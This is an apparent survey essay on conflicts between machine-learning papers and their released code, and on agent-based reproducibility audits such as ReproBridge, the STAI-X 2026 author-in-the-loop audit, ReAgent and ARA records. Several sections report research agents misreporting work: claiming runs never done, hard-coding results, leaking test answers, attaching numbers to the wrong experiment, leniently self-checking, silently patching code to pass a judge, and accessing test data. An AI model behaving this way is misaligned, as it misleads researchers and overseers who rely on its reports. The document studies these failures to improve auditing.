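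One of the findings shows why the effect is hard to guess. A paper describes a training loss as a distance, but the code squares it. The gradient of the plain distance has size 1 for any nonzero error, while the gradient of the squared distance grows with the error, from 0.2 at an error of 0.1 to 10 at an error of 5. The code's version therefore gives most of the weight to large errors and very little to small ones. Whether that makes the trained model better or worse depends on the data.

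### Where the rule fails

When attempts failed with both the original code and the refined artifact, the researchers found that the main causes included mismatches between paper and code, random variation, and typographical errors in the papers. Typographical errors are a problem for a rule that puts the paper first.

The paper by Keegan and Ruthotto contains a good example. To compare generated images with real ones, it uses the Fréchet distance, which in one dimension is

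(m₁ − m₂)² + v₁ + v₂ − 2√(v₁v₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the means of the two sets and v₁ and v₂ their variances. The formula in the paper has a minus sign before the second variance. If two sets are identical and have a variance of 4, the correct distance is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0, but the printed formula gives 4 − 4 − 8 = −8. A distance can't be negative, and the distances that the paper reports are all small positive numbers, so the authors' program presumably used the standard formula.

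An agent can catch this misprint by trying the formula on two identical sets, but that kind of test won't catch every error. The same appendix, for example, defines a "root-mean-square deviation" with a formula that omits the square root. If the mean squared deviation is 4, the name implies a value of 2, while the formula gives 4. Both look reasonable, and the code is the best evidence of which one the authors computed.

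"Follow the paper" is surely better read as following what its authors evidently meant, misprints aside. But this reading lets the agent use some of the judgement that a fixed rule was supposed to remove. An agent that is free to correct "obvious" errors can also mistake a step the authors intended for an error and change it.

A paper can also contradict itself. For ETTh1 data with half the values missing, Zhang and colleagues report the full model's error as 0.189 in their main results and 0.223 in a table comparing it with simplified versions. The difference affects the conclusion, because three of the four simplified versions beat the full model if its error is 0.223, but only one does, by 0.001, if its error is 0.189. The paper-first rule doesn't determine which number an agent should try to reproduce.

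The paper's procedure may also take too long to follow. One paper on statistical sampling required 100 rounds at each of three settings, and Opus 5 completed 55 before it ran short of time. The four models passed 64 of 76 attempts at this paper's tasks with the original code, but only 19 with the refined artifact. Opus 5 also cut some rounds in its attempt with the original code, and the measurements were sensitive to the hardware, so the rule only partly explains the difference.

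Finally, an artifact can preserve a wrong choice. In the first evaluation, 136 attempts that had succeeded with the original code failed with the refined artifact, and 84 of these produced a number outside the compatible range. The researchers list several possible reasons, including chance, but they acknowledge that ReproBridge may introduce a wrong setting, metric or repair that later agents inherit. Agents edited the program in 113 of 144 sessions with the original code, but in only 54 with the refined artifact. Most of that reduction is saved work, but an agent that doesn't need to open the code also has fewer chances to notice an error such as a wrong learning rate.

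## The STAI-X 2026 conference: reporting a conflict to the authors

ReproBridge's agents record which source they followed, which helps the next user, but nobody asks the paper's authors, who are often the only people who know which program they ran. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit at STAI-X 2026 in which agents checked the code behind 36 accepted papers before publication, and the organisers raised 20 problems with the authors. All the authors responded, but they had a strong reason to, because the conference kept papers with unresolved issues out of its proceedings. An agent that writes to a published paper's authors has no such leverage.

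### The two stages

Before the audit, authors fill in a checklist with one row for each figure or table of experimental results. Each row lists the script and command that produce the result, the expected output and running time, and how far a new run may differ from the published numbers. Authors also declare whether their materials can reproduce the result fully, partly or not at all, and explain what is missing.

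In the first stage, a checker agent takes one figure or table, compares the code with the paper and runs what it can within 30 minutes. A verifier agent then corrects any findings that the evidence doesn't support and decides whether the authors need to act. If so, the system drafts an issue with the evidence and a specific request. A human reviewer must approve the draft before it goes to the authors through the paper's private GitHub repository.

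In the second stage, the authors reply in the same thread and may revise their code. A checker tests their explanation against the new materials, a verifier recommends closing the issue or keeping it open, and a human reviewer decides. The agents save the command and raw output of every attempt. They work on a copy and leave the submitted code unchanged.

### Judging the evidence separately from the request

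The central idea of the design is that "did this result reproduce?" and "should we ask the authors to act?" are different questions. For each figure or table, the agents first describe the evidence as

S = (E, F, M)

E records whether the execution succeeded, meaning the computation produced new numbers or plot data. F lists findings that limited or undermined the check, such as missing code or too little time. M records whether the output matches the paper and stays empty if the execution failed. Human reviewers compare the figures.

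The verifier then decides on a request, A:

A = q(S, D, B, P)

D stands for the authors' declarations, B for the audit's budget and P for the conference's policy. The function q is a judgement guided by written rules, not a calculation.

Two cases from the audit show why S alone isn't enough. One experiment would have taken five hours, over the 30-minute limit, and the checker also found that its core code was missing. The verifier recommended asking the authors for the code, since more computing time would not have supplied it. In the other case, a demonstration covered only one city, as the authors had declared. The agents recorded the remaining results as unverified and made no request.

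The audit covered 74 figures and 59 tables, with these outcomes in the first stage:

| | Authors needed to act | No request warranted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution succeeded | 3 | 45 | 48 |
| Execution failed | 17 | 68 | 85 |

An agent that wrote to the authors after every failed run would have sent 85 requests, 68 of which the verifier judged unnecessary. It would also have missed three cases in which the code ran but gave mismatched or incomplete output. The most common obstacle was the auditors' limited time or resources, which prevented full reproduction of 68 results. These are not exactly the same 68, because six of them did lead to a request.

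### A mean squared error under the wrong heading

Dong and colleagues explain the process with an invented submission to avoid identifying a real one. The invented paper reports a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 0.80 for Model A and 0.60 for Model B. The checklist gives a command that should reproduce both numbers to within 0.001. Running it produces 0.64 and 0.36. Because the command ran successfully, the values don't match, and the checklist doesn't explain the gap, the verifier recommends a request and a reviewer approves it.

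Since 0.80² = 0.64 and 0.60² = 0.36, the script evidently left out the square root and printed the mean squared error under an RMSE heading. The author confirms this and adds the square root. A new run gives 0.80 and 0.60, and the reviewer closes the issue.

Here the paper was right and the released code was wrong. The mistake would still have mattered to someone who used the code's output, because Model B's error is 25% lower than Model A's by the correct measure but appears 44% lower by the code's measure.

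The final match is convincing because the repair follows from the definition of RMSE. The match would be much weaker evidence if the author had changed an unexplained constant until the script printed the published values. A checker therefore has to read the revised code as well as run it.

### What it meant to close an issue

The 20 issues came from ten papers, and one paper had nine of them. Fourteen of the issues involved missing code. All ten teams updated their code, and two also revised their manuscripts.

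After the authors replied, the agents recommended closing 15 issues. They had run the code successfully for nine of these. For the other six, they had confirmed only that the missing code was now there and had not verified full reproduction. Reviewers closed the remaining five issues, two without hearing more from the authors and three after further clarification.

In one of those two cases, the agent had reported a calculation as missing because it wasn't in the script the checklist named. The reviewer found it elsewhere in the repository and withdrew the finding. In the other case, the reviewer confirmed that a figure of running times could be redrawn from the authors' own measurements, and accepted that nobody had repeated all the timings.

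"Closed" therefore means that a reviewer considered the concern adequately addressed. A later agent that took it to mean "reproduced" would be wrong about at least six of the 20 results and would also miss the 68 failed checks that never became issues.

### Do declarations inform the agent or excuse the authors?

Dong and colleagues repeated the first stage on the ten papers that had received issues, three times with the authors' completed checklists and three times with blank ones. Each run covered the same 39 figures and tables. With completed checklists, the agents flagged 22, 25 and 21 of them as needing action from the authors, or 58.1% overall. With blank checklists, they flagged 28, 29 and 27, or 71.8%.

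Dong and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the checklists brought the authors' knowledge into the audit. That is plausible, but the same figures would appear if the checklists had led the agents to drop justified requests. Deciding between these explanations would require checking which of the 16 extra requests were justified.

The individual cases are mixed. For one figure, the authors had promised a script that calculated the plotted measurements. All three agents with the checklist noticed that the script was missing and asked for it, and the authors' declaration gave them grounds to do so. An agent with a blank checklist noticed the same gap but accepted it, treating the script as additional analysis because the main model code was there.

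In another paper's checklist, the authors told agents to assemble a table from saved results. All three agents given this checklist did so, and they cited it as the reason for not rerunning the experiments. One agent given a blank checklist traced the values further back and found that the code generating the data used a different threshold from the one in the paper. An audit should catch this kind of discrepancy, but the authors' instructions led the other agents away from it, though the authors presumably didn't intend to hide it.

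In practice, declarations affect S as well as the request, because they influence which code the agent opens and runs. The formula omits this effect, since D appears in A but not in S. It would be safer to have one agent inspect the code without the checklist, then give its findings and the checklist to the verifier. The authors' explanations could still prevent a needless request, but they could not prevent the agent from discovering a conflict. This would take more work, and the agent would lose useful help in finding the right script. A version that takes less work would use the checklist for the main check and add a short search outside the path the authors specified.

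Deliberate persuasion is also a risk. Dong and colleagues cite an adversarial test of an assistant that assessed NeurIPS checklists against manuscripts without running code. Rewriting the checklist explanations made the assistant's evaluations more favourable, although the manuscripts hadn't changed.

### What authors could confirm in other audits

The clearest evidence that contacting authors is worthwhile comes from software engineering. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) presents Artisan, an agent that writes a script to regenerate a paper's table from the released code and data. The agent sees the table with its digits replaced by question marks. On 60 tables from 23 papers, it produced a valid script for 44.

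When a script seemed sound but its output disagreed with the paper, Baek and Pradel investigated. They found 20 inconsistencies in 13 papers whose code and data had already passed a conference's review. They left out four rounding errors as too minor and reported the other 16 to the authors.

| Cause | Found | Reported | Confirmed by authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public code or data differed from the version behind the paper | 9 | 9 | 9 |
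| Error in copying numbers into the paper | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Wrong rounding | 4 | 0 | – |
| Error in the released code or data | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first row is the best argument for writing to authors, because an outsider can seldom tell from the files that a paper was based on another version. The authors confirmed all nine such cases, fixed both errors in the released materials, and planned to correct three tables in their papers. Baek and Pradel still left a human expert to decide whether there was a bug and where it was.

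In their study, an agent also repaired one conflict instead of reporting it. One paper gave p-values corrected for multiple testing, but its code saved the values before applying the correction. When Artisan's automatic judge rejected the uncorrected values, the agent added the correction to its own script and passed. Baek and Pradel describe this error, but their list of 20 inconsistencies has no entry for that table, presumably because the repaired script's output matched the table. An agent whose task is to match a table needs a separate instruction to report what it had to change.

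The MLSys 2026 conference also sent an agent's findings to authors, who fixed or clarified the problems before the agent checked again. According to Dong and colleagues, the agent sometimes reviewed the authors' training logs instead of repeating the full training. The authors choose which logs to supply, so the agent has to check that the settings and final scores in them match the paper.

Human reviewers of code and data don't always get to converse this much with authors. Under SPIN's *Artifact Evaluation*, a set of instructions for a conference's reviewers, reviewers test early on whether the software runs and document error messages so that authors can debug them. This is their only exchange with the authors, so a reviewer who found a conflict later, while comparing results, could not ask about it.

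### Public verdicts at ICML 2026

Open Reproductions took a very different approach. Hugging Face and the research site AlphaXiv invited people to have coding agents reproduce ICML 2026 papers and publish the results claim by claim. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), an automated judge checked each published logbook, and verified claims counted towards a leaderboard. Hugging Face's guide for the agents has good rules about evidence, such as requiring an agent to label a reduced experiment as a "toy" and explain why it couldn't run the real one. But the guide has no step for asking the authors before publishing.

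In 19 days, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim and 23% (about 510) had at least one claim that an agent had falsified or that was contested. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so for many of the negative verdicts, another team may have reached a positive one.

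Some of the findings were real and important, including a flawed theorem and a loss function that differed between theory and code. Authors whom the project contacted confirmed several results and began corrections. But further review showed that some of the supposed falsifications were wrong. Dong and colleagues describe one case in which the organisers withdrew an accusation because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. If a paper gives 250 milliseconds and a script prints 0.25 seconds, for example, a program that compares only the digits will wrongly report a thousandfold difference.

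The authors could probably have pointed this out in one sentence. An agent could also have caught it alone by checking the units when it saw a ratio of almost exactly 1,000. The reviewing system in *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) has a more general safeguard. It counts a run as evidence about a claim only if the dataset, metric and evaluated model all match those in the paper. Adding the unit to that list would be an easy improvement.

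A verdict can also mislead even when its details are accurate. *Falsification logbook*, a public record, declares all six claims of a paper falsified after recalculating figures from the paper's own tables, without running a model. One claim is that accuracy fell by 45% on harder problems. The logbook's figure is 26.13 percentage points, or 35.19%. If that is right, the paper needs a correction, but models still did much worse on harder problems. "The fall is 35%, not 45%" would tell a reader more than "falsified".

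Press coverage can magnify such verdicts. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) ("OpenAI researcher: we no longer read papers") covers an audit of all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026. SAI, an organisation co-founded by a University of Chicago computer scientist, completed 105 reproductions, and only eight papers had more than 80% of their claims confirmed. The article presents this as part of a credibility crisis, alongside an OpenAI researcher's remark about exaggeration and fakery. But the causes it lists include missing files, broken software dependencies and models that are no longer available. A count of failures is poor evidence of dishonesty, since most failed runs at STAI-X didn't even justify sending the authors a question.

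### What a fair report contains

A fair report gives the authors enough detail to find the problem, or to show that the agent is wrong, without repeating the whole audit. For the RMSE example, it could look like this:

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Location | The table of errors for Models A and B; the script and commit that the agent ran |
| What each source gives | Paper: RMSE of 0.80 and 0.60. Script: 0.64 and 0.36 under an RMSE heading |
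| How to repeat the check | The exact command, the input data and the raw output |
| Size of the gap | 0.16 and 0.24, compared with a stated tolerance of 0.001 |
| Limits of the check | The agent ran the released code unchanged on the supplied inputs and did not test other data |
| Possible explanation | Each printed value is the square of the published one, so the script may omit the square root |
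| Request | Confirm which measure the script should print, and correct the script or the table |

The request is a question because the agent doesn't yet know which source is wrong. FactReview, by Yue and colleagues, labels a claim "flawed" only if no reasonable explanation from the authors would change the conclusion. If an answer could settle the doubt, the system labels the claim "questioned" and phrases its advice as a question. If the evidence is too thin, the claim is "unverified" and the report lists the missing materials. In a test on 300 papers, the system labeled 79.2% of claims correctly, so a person should still check the label before anyone sends the report.

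FactReview also records whether a mismatch already appears in data or logs that the authors released. An agent should do the same, because a mismatch in the authors' own files can't have been caused by the auditor's computer. If the agent had to repair the code to run it, the report should include those changes, since they might have caused the mismatch.

The report should leave out motives. A wrong number is compatible with carelessness, an old file or fraud, and the code seldom shows which.

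### Private, public or withheld

If the agent trained with the code's learning rate instead of the paper's, it should disclose that in its results whatever the authors say, and it need not wait for their reply. The disclosure describes the agent's own choice and doesn't accuse anyone of an error.

The agent should take more care when alleging an error. It should withhold the allegation if a declared limitation explains the gap, if its own setup may have caused the failure, or if the gap is trivial, like the rounding errors that Baek and Pradel left out. It can still record the result as unverified. Even a precise detector produces many doubtful reports at scale. If experts' ratings of AuditOwl's findings hold for all 609, about 60 were incorrect or trivial.

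If only the authors can settle the matter, the agent should first ask them privately. In one quick STAI-X thread, a reviewer asked which files belonged to a demonstration, the author answered within six hours, and the reviewer closed the issue within 15 hours. Other cases took longer. A person should approve the message and be available to answer the reply, because authors who receive an unsigned message from an agent have no one to tell if it is wrong. Conference reviewers can remain anonymous to authors, as they do under USENIX's rules for evaluating code and data, because the conference is accountable for them.

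A private exchange is not enough when other people already use the work. Fixing Informer's data loader privately, for example, would have left copies in other repositories broken. The public notice in the FITS repository reached at least some users of those copies. For a published paper, a public issue in its code repository is often a good compromise, because users can see the question and the authors can answer it there. A larger investigation may belong in a reviewed venue such as the reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for that track.

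Sometimes the evidence is plain enough to publish without asking first. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists conference submissions and preprints whose own text describes some of the reported results as placeholders for real measurements. Shah found them with an automated search, checked the matches by hand and excluded many ambiguous ones. Shah links to submissions and quotes their wording so readers can check the evidence. Shah also warns that the statements don't establish whether anyone intended to mislead, although the word "fabrications" in the title suggests intent.

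If authors don't answer a private question, the agent's operator can publish the evidence along with the date the question was sent. An error that others are copying justifies a shorter wait than a misprint in an appendix. If the accusation proves wrong, the operator should withdraw it in the same place and just as prominently, because a reader who finds only the accusation has no reason to look for a correction.

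## Papers written by agents, and errors passed from one agent to another

Someone who finds a conflict between a human-written paper and its code can ask the authors what they ran. If an agent wrote both the paper and the code, there may be nobody to ask. The person who started the agent may not have followed its work, and a new session of the same model would have to read the files like any other auditor. But an agent works through commands and files, so its operator can save everything it ran. An auditor may then have both the program and the logs behind a reported number, a record that human authors seldom publish.

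Some discrepancies in human research arise because different people write the paper and the code, but the two can also disagree when a single agent writes both. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Text* that research agents often produce and revise the document, code and experiments separately. A late change to one may never reach the others.

### Auditing the AutoSOTA repositories

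Shen and colleagues built ReAgent, a system that checks agents' reports against their code. They tested it on AutoSOTA, a research system whose agents try to improve on the best results of existing AI models. AutoSOTA has released 188 repositories, but they could audit only 96. Among the rest, 79 lacked data or trained models, ten lacked source code and three lacked a report. They treated these 92 as unverifiable rather than inconsistent.

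ReAgent looks for two classes of inconsistency. Dynamic inconsistencies appear when someone runs the code and it fails or performs far below the reported result. Static ones can be found just by reading. The table shows how many of each type people confirmed in the 96 repositories.

| Static inconsistency | What the agent did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Different implementation | Described one algorithm and coded another | 10 |
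| Leakage | Let test data or answers influence training or tuning | 7 |
| False settings | Reported settings that the code lacks or replaces with arbitrary values | 4 |
| Missing implementation | Described a method that the code lacks | 4 |
| Dummy implementation | Defined a module that the program bypasses or never calls | 1 |
| Hard-coded result | Typed in a figure instead of computing it | 1 |
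| Fabricated dataset | Claimed a real dataset but generated synthetic data or used a small part of the real one | 0 |

Twenty-eight repositories had at least one static issue. Most of the issue types start from a claim in the report, so the list poorly covers details that the paper leaves out.

The audit found no fabricated datasets, which is encouraging, but it excluded repositories whose data was unavailable, and an agent has most reason to invent data when it can't get the real data. Other systems seem to use real data less consistently. *YouRA* (2026) presents a research system of the same name and classifies 27 of that system's 30 papers as based on real data, compared with 17 of 30 from AI Scientist V2 and 11 of 30 from MLR-Agent. The remaining papers aren't necessarily dishonest, since a paper can openly use synthetic data.

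ReAgent's audit has two stages. It first extracts each claim with its dataset, metric, settings and result, finds the corresponding code, notes possible conflicts and specifies what to run. In the second stage, one agent plans the tests and another runs them. The agent running the tests may repair file paths and software settings but may not change the method. ReAgent then labels each result as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced.

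The "blocked" label prevents some false accusations. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent got 30.66 because it could run only the final evaluation. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so the lower score was not evidence of whether the report was accurate.

Thirty-three repositories reproduced their reported numbers, including 8 of the 28 with a static issue (29%) and 25 of the 68 without one (37%). Static issues were therefore only slightly less common among the repositories that reproduced their numbers (24%) than among all 96 (29%). In one repository, the report said an improvement came from estimating how likely each person was to receive a treatment, but the code used another technique.

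Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and with Static-Audit, a method they adapted from earlier work. All three used GPT-5.4. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Repositories with static issues found | False alarms among the rest | Correct on whether running the code supported the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Audit | 28 of 28 | 66 of 68 | Not tested |
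| Codex | 19 of 28 | 47 of 68 | 76 of 96 |
| ReAgent | 23 of 28 | 16 of 68 | 87 of 96 |

Static-Audit found every problem, but only by flagging almost every repository. ReAgent was much more selective, but 16 of its 39 flags were wrong. Its static verdict was correct for 75 repositories, whereas a program that cleared every repository would have been correct for 68. ReAgent is therefore better suited to choosing which repositories a person should examine than to giving a final verdict.

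### Papers that describe work the agent didn't do

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on open research problems. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set conditions that a good follow-up must meet. For each problem, nine agents each received the original paper, code and data, ran experiments and wrote a new paper.

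None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. Lee and colleagues found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 papers, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and false claims of completed work in 68. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the judgments and gives typical examples. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Another claimed ten random seeds, but the agent had run nine. These claims look more like descriptions of plans the agents didn't finish carrying out than inventions.

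A paper failed the integrity check if it missed a single criterion, so 84% of papers failed even though only 20% of the individual criteria did (469 of 2,376). The agents differed so much that an average over all nine is a poor guide to the best current agent. GPT-6-Astra had 11 of its 15 papers pass and no mismatches between paper and code, while six of the nine agents had no papers pass.

GPT-6-Astra was also the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, and it passed 12, whereas GPT-6-Astra had passed six. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents above Anthropic's and the open-weight ones, so favouritism probably doesn't explain OpenAI's lead. But the number of failures depends heavily on the judge.

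Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. The agent then wrote a program to check for missing runs, but took the list of expected runs from that same script. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The check could have caught the omission if the agent had used its original plan instead.

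### Real numbers attached to the wrong result

Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand. For 53 of the numbers, the agent's files did not support the paper's statement. Six of those had no source in the files, and the other 47 were real values that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 81% of unsupported numbers were misplaced in this way.

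In one case, a paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the score came from the baseline. In another, a reported overhead of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. A program that only searches the files for a reported value will miss most such errors. In the researchers' tests, such a search accepted 87% to 95% of unsupported numbers.

Their own checker also compares words. Let C be the set of words around a number in the paper and E the words in the name and location of a matching entry in the files. The score is

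|C ∩ E| / ( √|C ∪ E| · √|C| )

where the bars count words, ∩ means words in both sets and ∪ means words in either. If the paper's sentence has eight relevant words, the file entry has four, and they share three, the score is 3/(√9 · √8), or about 0.35. The checker requires at least 0.12. It then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers and certifies the original only if it scores higher than all of them. This guards against chance matches in files that contain thousands of values.

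People judged that 78 of 85 numbers certified by the checker were correctly sourced. But the checker certified only about a quarter of all reported results, and most of the rest were correctly sourced too, so a missing certificate is a reason to look further, not evidence of an error. A language model given the same file entries accepted nearly all the correctly sourced numbers, but also 19 of the 47 misplaced ones. In the part of the sample kept for testing, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were correctly sourced.

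### A society of 936 agents

These studies examine agents working separately. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint released on alphaXiv on 19 November 2026, examines 936 agents that could read and criticise one another's work. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, lists its authors as Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 others. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 35 human laboratories ran the agents for twelve weeks. The agents shared a preprint server and chat rooms and wrote 936 studies. They also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

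The record made some checks reliable. Maier reports that agents reproduced every headline finding they recalculated from the saved outputs. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publishing, making 32 corrections in total.

The clearest case of agents catching one another's errors came from a journal that one laboratory's agents founded. When credit ran out and the journal's referees stopped working, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious conflict in each within 15 minutes. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key, one prompt gave the model the functions it was meant to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

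The editor posted a warning about someone else's code, which led another agent to check its own submission 100 seconds later, find leaked answers and withdraw it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant.

Referees who read only the text did much worse. They objected to the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but also in 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. An agent that learned from such reviews would have little reason to disclose a conflict, since disclosure hardly reduced objections and silence might have helped. A guest editor got more useful results by turning 276 criticisms into scripts and running them on the data. The scripts overturned the main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones.

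The ledger could not prevent misinterpretation. Of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% presented the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof of no effect. Agents also once plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement, and every number in such a plot could match its file.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. But according to Maier, the agents' higher overall scores came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results, and papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human preprints.

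Maier describes several errors that agents caught, but no case in which a later study adopted another agent's false result. This is only mildly reassuring. Citation chains were no deeper than chance would predict, so agents may seldom have built on earlier findings. Many agents also ran on the same model families and shared blind spots, so they could make the same mistake without one passing it to another.

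### How an unflagged conflict reaches later work

The best-documented way errors spread is through copied code. The forecasting loader that dropped test data spread this way among human researchers, and agents that reuse public repositories can inherit the same fault. Agents can also pick up bad methods from one another. Constantin (2026) writes in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that an invalid shortcut spread within 27 minutes among 100 agents working on mathematical conjectures, and that about a quarter of the agents reported it. Refined artifacts like ReproBridge's could also pass on a wrong setting.

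The evidence on baseline numbers is also direct, but again it comes mainly from human researchers, who copied forecasting scores from one paper's table to the next. *Into the Unknown* shows that agents can start such a chain, since 15 of the 135 papers misreported baseline results, 12 of them from the three open-weight agents. Misplaced numbers can also mislead later agents. If a paper gives its new method the baseline's score, an agent that copies the score will compare its own work with the wrong program.

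There is good evidence of how errors start in the summaries that agents pass to one another, but less of how far they spread. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined systems in which several agents research a question and a coordinating agent writes the report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the coordinator, even though it had one of the lowest error rates when the researchers assessed each agent separately. The figure was 52.6% for MS-Agent and 100% for TrajectoryKit. Most of these errors concerned citations, not code, but they show that a summary can be wrong when the findings it summarizes are right. An agent that reads only the summary may therefore repeat an error that the agent that did the research never made.

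Errors could also spread through training data, though this is so far only an inference from how training works. If developers train a model on agents' papers and repositories, the model could learn a faulty procedure as normal practice. The risk is greater if developers reward the model for matching published numbers, because repeating a mistake can then bring more reward than correcting it. It would take a controlled experiment to show that a particular conflict between paper and code in the training data changes what a model later does.

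### Research artifacts made for agents

Errors are easier to stop on each route if the next agent can see where a result came from. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose a format for this, the Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*. Based on 8,921 requirements for 23 machine-learning papers, they estimate that papers fully specify only 45.4% of the details needed to reproduce them.

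An ARA has four connected parts:

- the scientific reasoning, with each claim stated separately and linked to the experiments that test it
- the code, with an explanation of every setting
- a history of decisions, including failed experiments and abandoned ideas
- the raw outputs that support the claims

An agent could start from a claimed accuracy and follow the record's links to the experiment, the code and the score. A second agent could receive the code and instructions without the outputs, so that it couldn't copy the expected answer. A background program builds the record for new work from the researcher's conversations with an agent, and a compiler builds it for older work from the paper and repository.

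In tests on existing benchmarks, agents using ARAs answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, compared with 72.4% for agents using the paper and its repository. The rate of successful reproduction rose less, from 57.4% to 64.4%. Finding a detail is apparently easier than getting an experiment to work. When agents tried to extend earlier research, records of past failures sped them up but could also discourage a capable agent from trying something different.

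A link between a claim and code shows where to look, but not whether the code matches the claim. An agent that attaches a number to the wrong experiment in a paper can make the same mistake in an ARA. For older work, if the paper gives one learning rate and the repository another, the compiler can preserve both, but it can't determine which one the authors used unless a record of that survives.

Two features of the format could hide conflicts. For research on algorithms, an ARA may keep only the core modules and let later agents rewrite the surrounding code. That would remove a faulty data loader, but it could also remove the evidence that the loader had affected the published scores. In PPO, some of the steps that mattered most, such as reward scaling, were outside the central formula. The format has a place for such steps, but someone has to recognise that they matter. Liu, Pei and colleagues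 also remove hedges from the text to save space, but a phrase such as "probably the setting used" could be the only warning that the setting is a guess.

Their test of whether an ARA is complete is also hard to fail. They count an artifact as sufficient if a capable enough agent could reproduce the main claim from it alone. When an agent fails, the artifact may be missing something or the agent may not be capable enough, and the definition gives no way to tell which.

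A fixed record also can't include problems that people discover later. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) addresses this with Lara, a language for recording claims with the reasons and objections that bear on them. A Lara record can include an improvement and a later experiment in which it disappeared, so an agent can compare the conditions of the two before building on the result.

Once someone finds an error, the record should also show which later results depend on it. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can work inside one project. The system saves the state of the research after every action. When an auditing agent found that the system had gained access to test data, the researchers located the round responsible, restored an earlier state, blocked the access and repeated the affected work. They could do this because every later step was in the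 same record. If another team had already copied a score from that project into its own paper, restoring the earlier state would not have corrected the copy.

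## What the cases have in common, and a procedure for agents

When a score is corrected, its copies can be updated only if they include a record of where the score came from and which choices produced it. So an agent has to handle a conflict in a way it can write down and someone else can check. The table compares the main conflicts so far, several of which have different answers for different purposes.

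| Case | Type of conflict | Which source proved right, and for what | What exposed it | What happened while nobody flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's extra steps | Mostly paper omissions | The code, for PPO's usual performance | Comparing code with paper, then training with and without the steps | Researchers credited the clipped objective with gains that came largely from other steps |
| Loss averaging in PPO code for language models | Difference | The formula, for following the gradient of expected reward; which rule trains best is unsettled | Deriving the loss and reading five codebases | Growth in answer length looked like stronger evidence of reasoning than it was |
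| Forecasting loader | Difference | The paper, for a model's accuracy; the code, for recovering old scores | An outside researcher found the dropped batch | Other teams copied the loader and the scores, and some rankings were wrong |
| Bioinformatics loss | Code omission | Presumably the paper, for the published method | Asking the authors | The wrong version stayed public, with unknown effects on its users |
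| PianoMime's reward | Difference | The code, for what the authors ran | Comparing the reward functions, then asking the first author | No recorded harm, but a reimplementation would have used the wrong reward |
| HELIX's training settings | The paper gave only ranges | An older commit, for recovering the reported number | Searching the repository's history | An agent that kept the latest settings missed the compatible range |
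| Keegan and Ruthotto's learning rate | Difference | Unsettled | Reading both sources | Unknown |
| TinyImageNet labels | Silent bug | The paper's number, for the model's true loss | A loss worse than guessing | An agent measured a loss of 8.898 instead of about 2.3 |
| AutoSOTA's treatment estimates | Difference | The code, for what produced the improvement | An audit of the report against the code | The report credited a technique that the code did not use |

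Neither the paper nor the code was right often enough to be trusted every time. Reading the paper and the latest code seldom settled a case. Most were settled by a training run, an old commit, an implausible number or an answer from the authors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research by groups of agents, describes a similar gap in automated checking. Verifiers given execution logs caught nearly all the execution failures that researchers had planted, but they caught fewer inconsistencies between paper and code.

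A single setting in a data loader did the widest damage because so many teams copied it. The size of an error is therefore a poor guide to how important it is to flag. GRPO is missing from the table because its paper and code agreed on the division by answer length. A procedure for resolving conflicts between a paper and its code would not have caught that problem.

### Four positions

The case for following the paper starts with its purpose. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that the paper conveys the ideas and gives readers grounds for judging them, while the code supports the paper and has to be faithful to it. Reviewers accepted the method described in the text, and an agent that implements something else has not tested that method. An agent can also decide to follow the paper before it has seen any scores.

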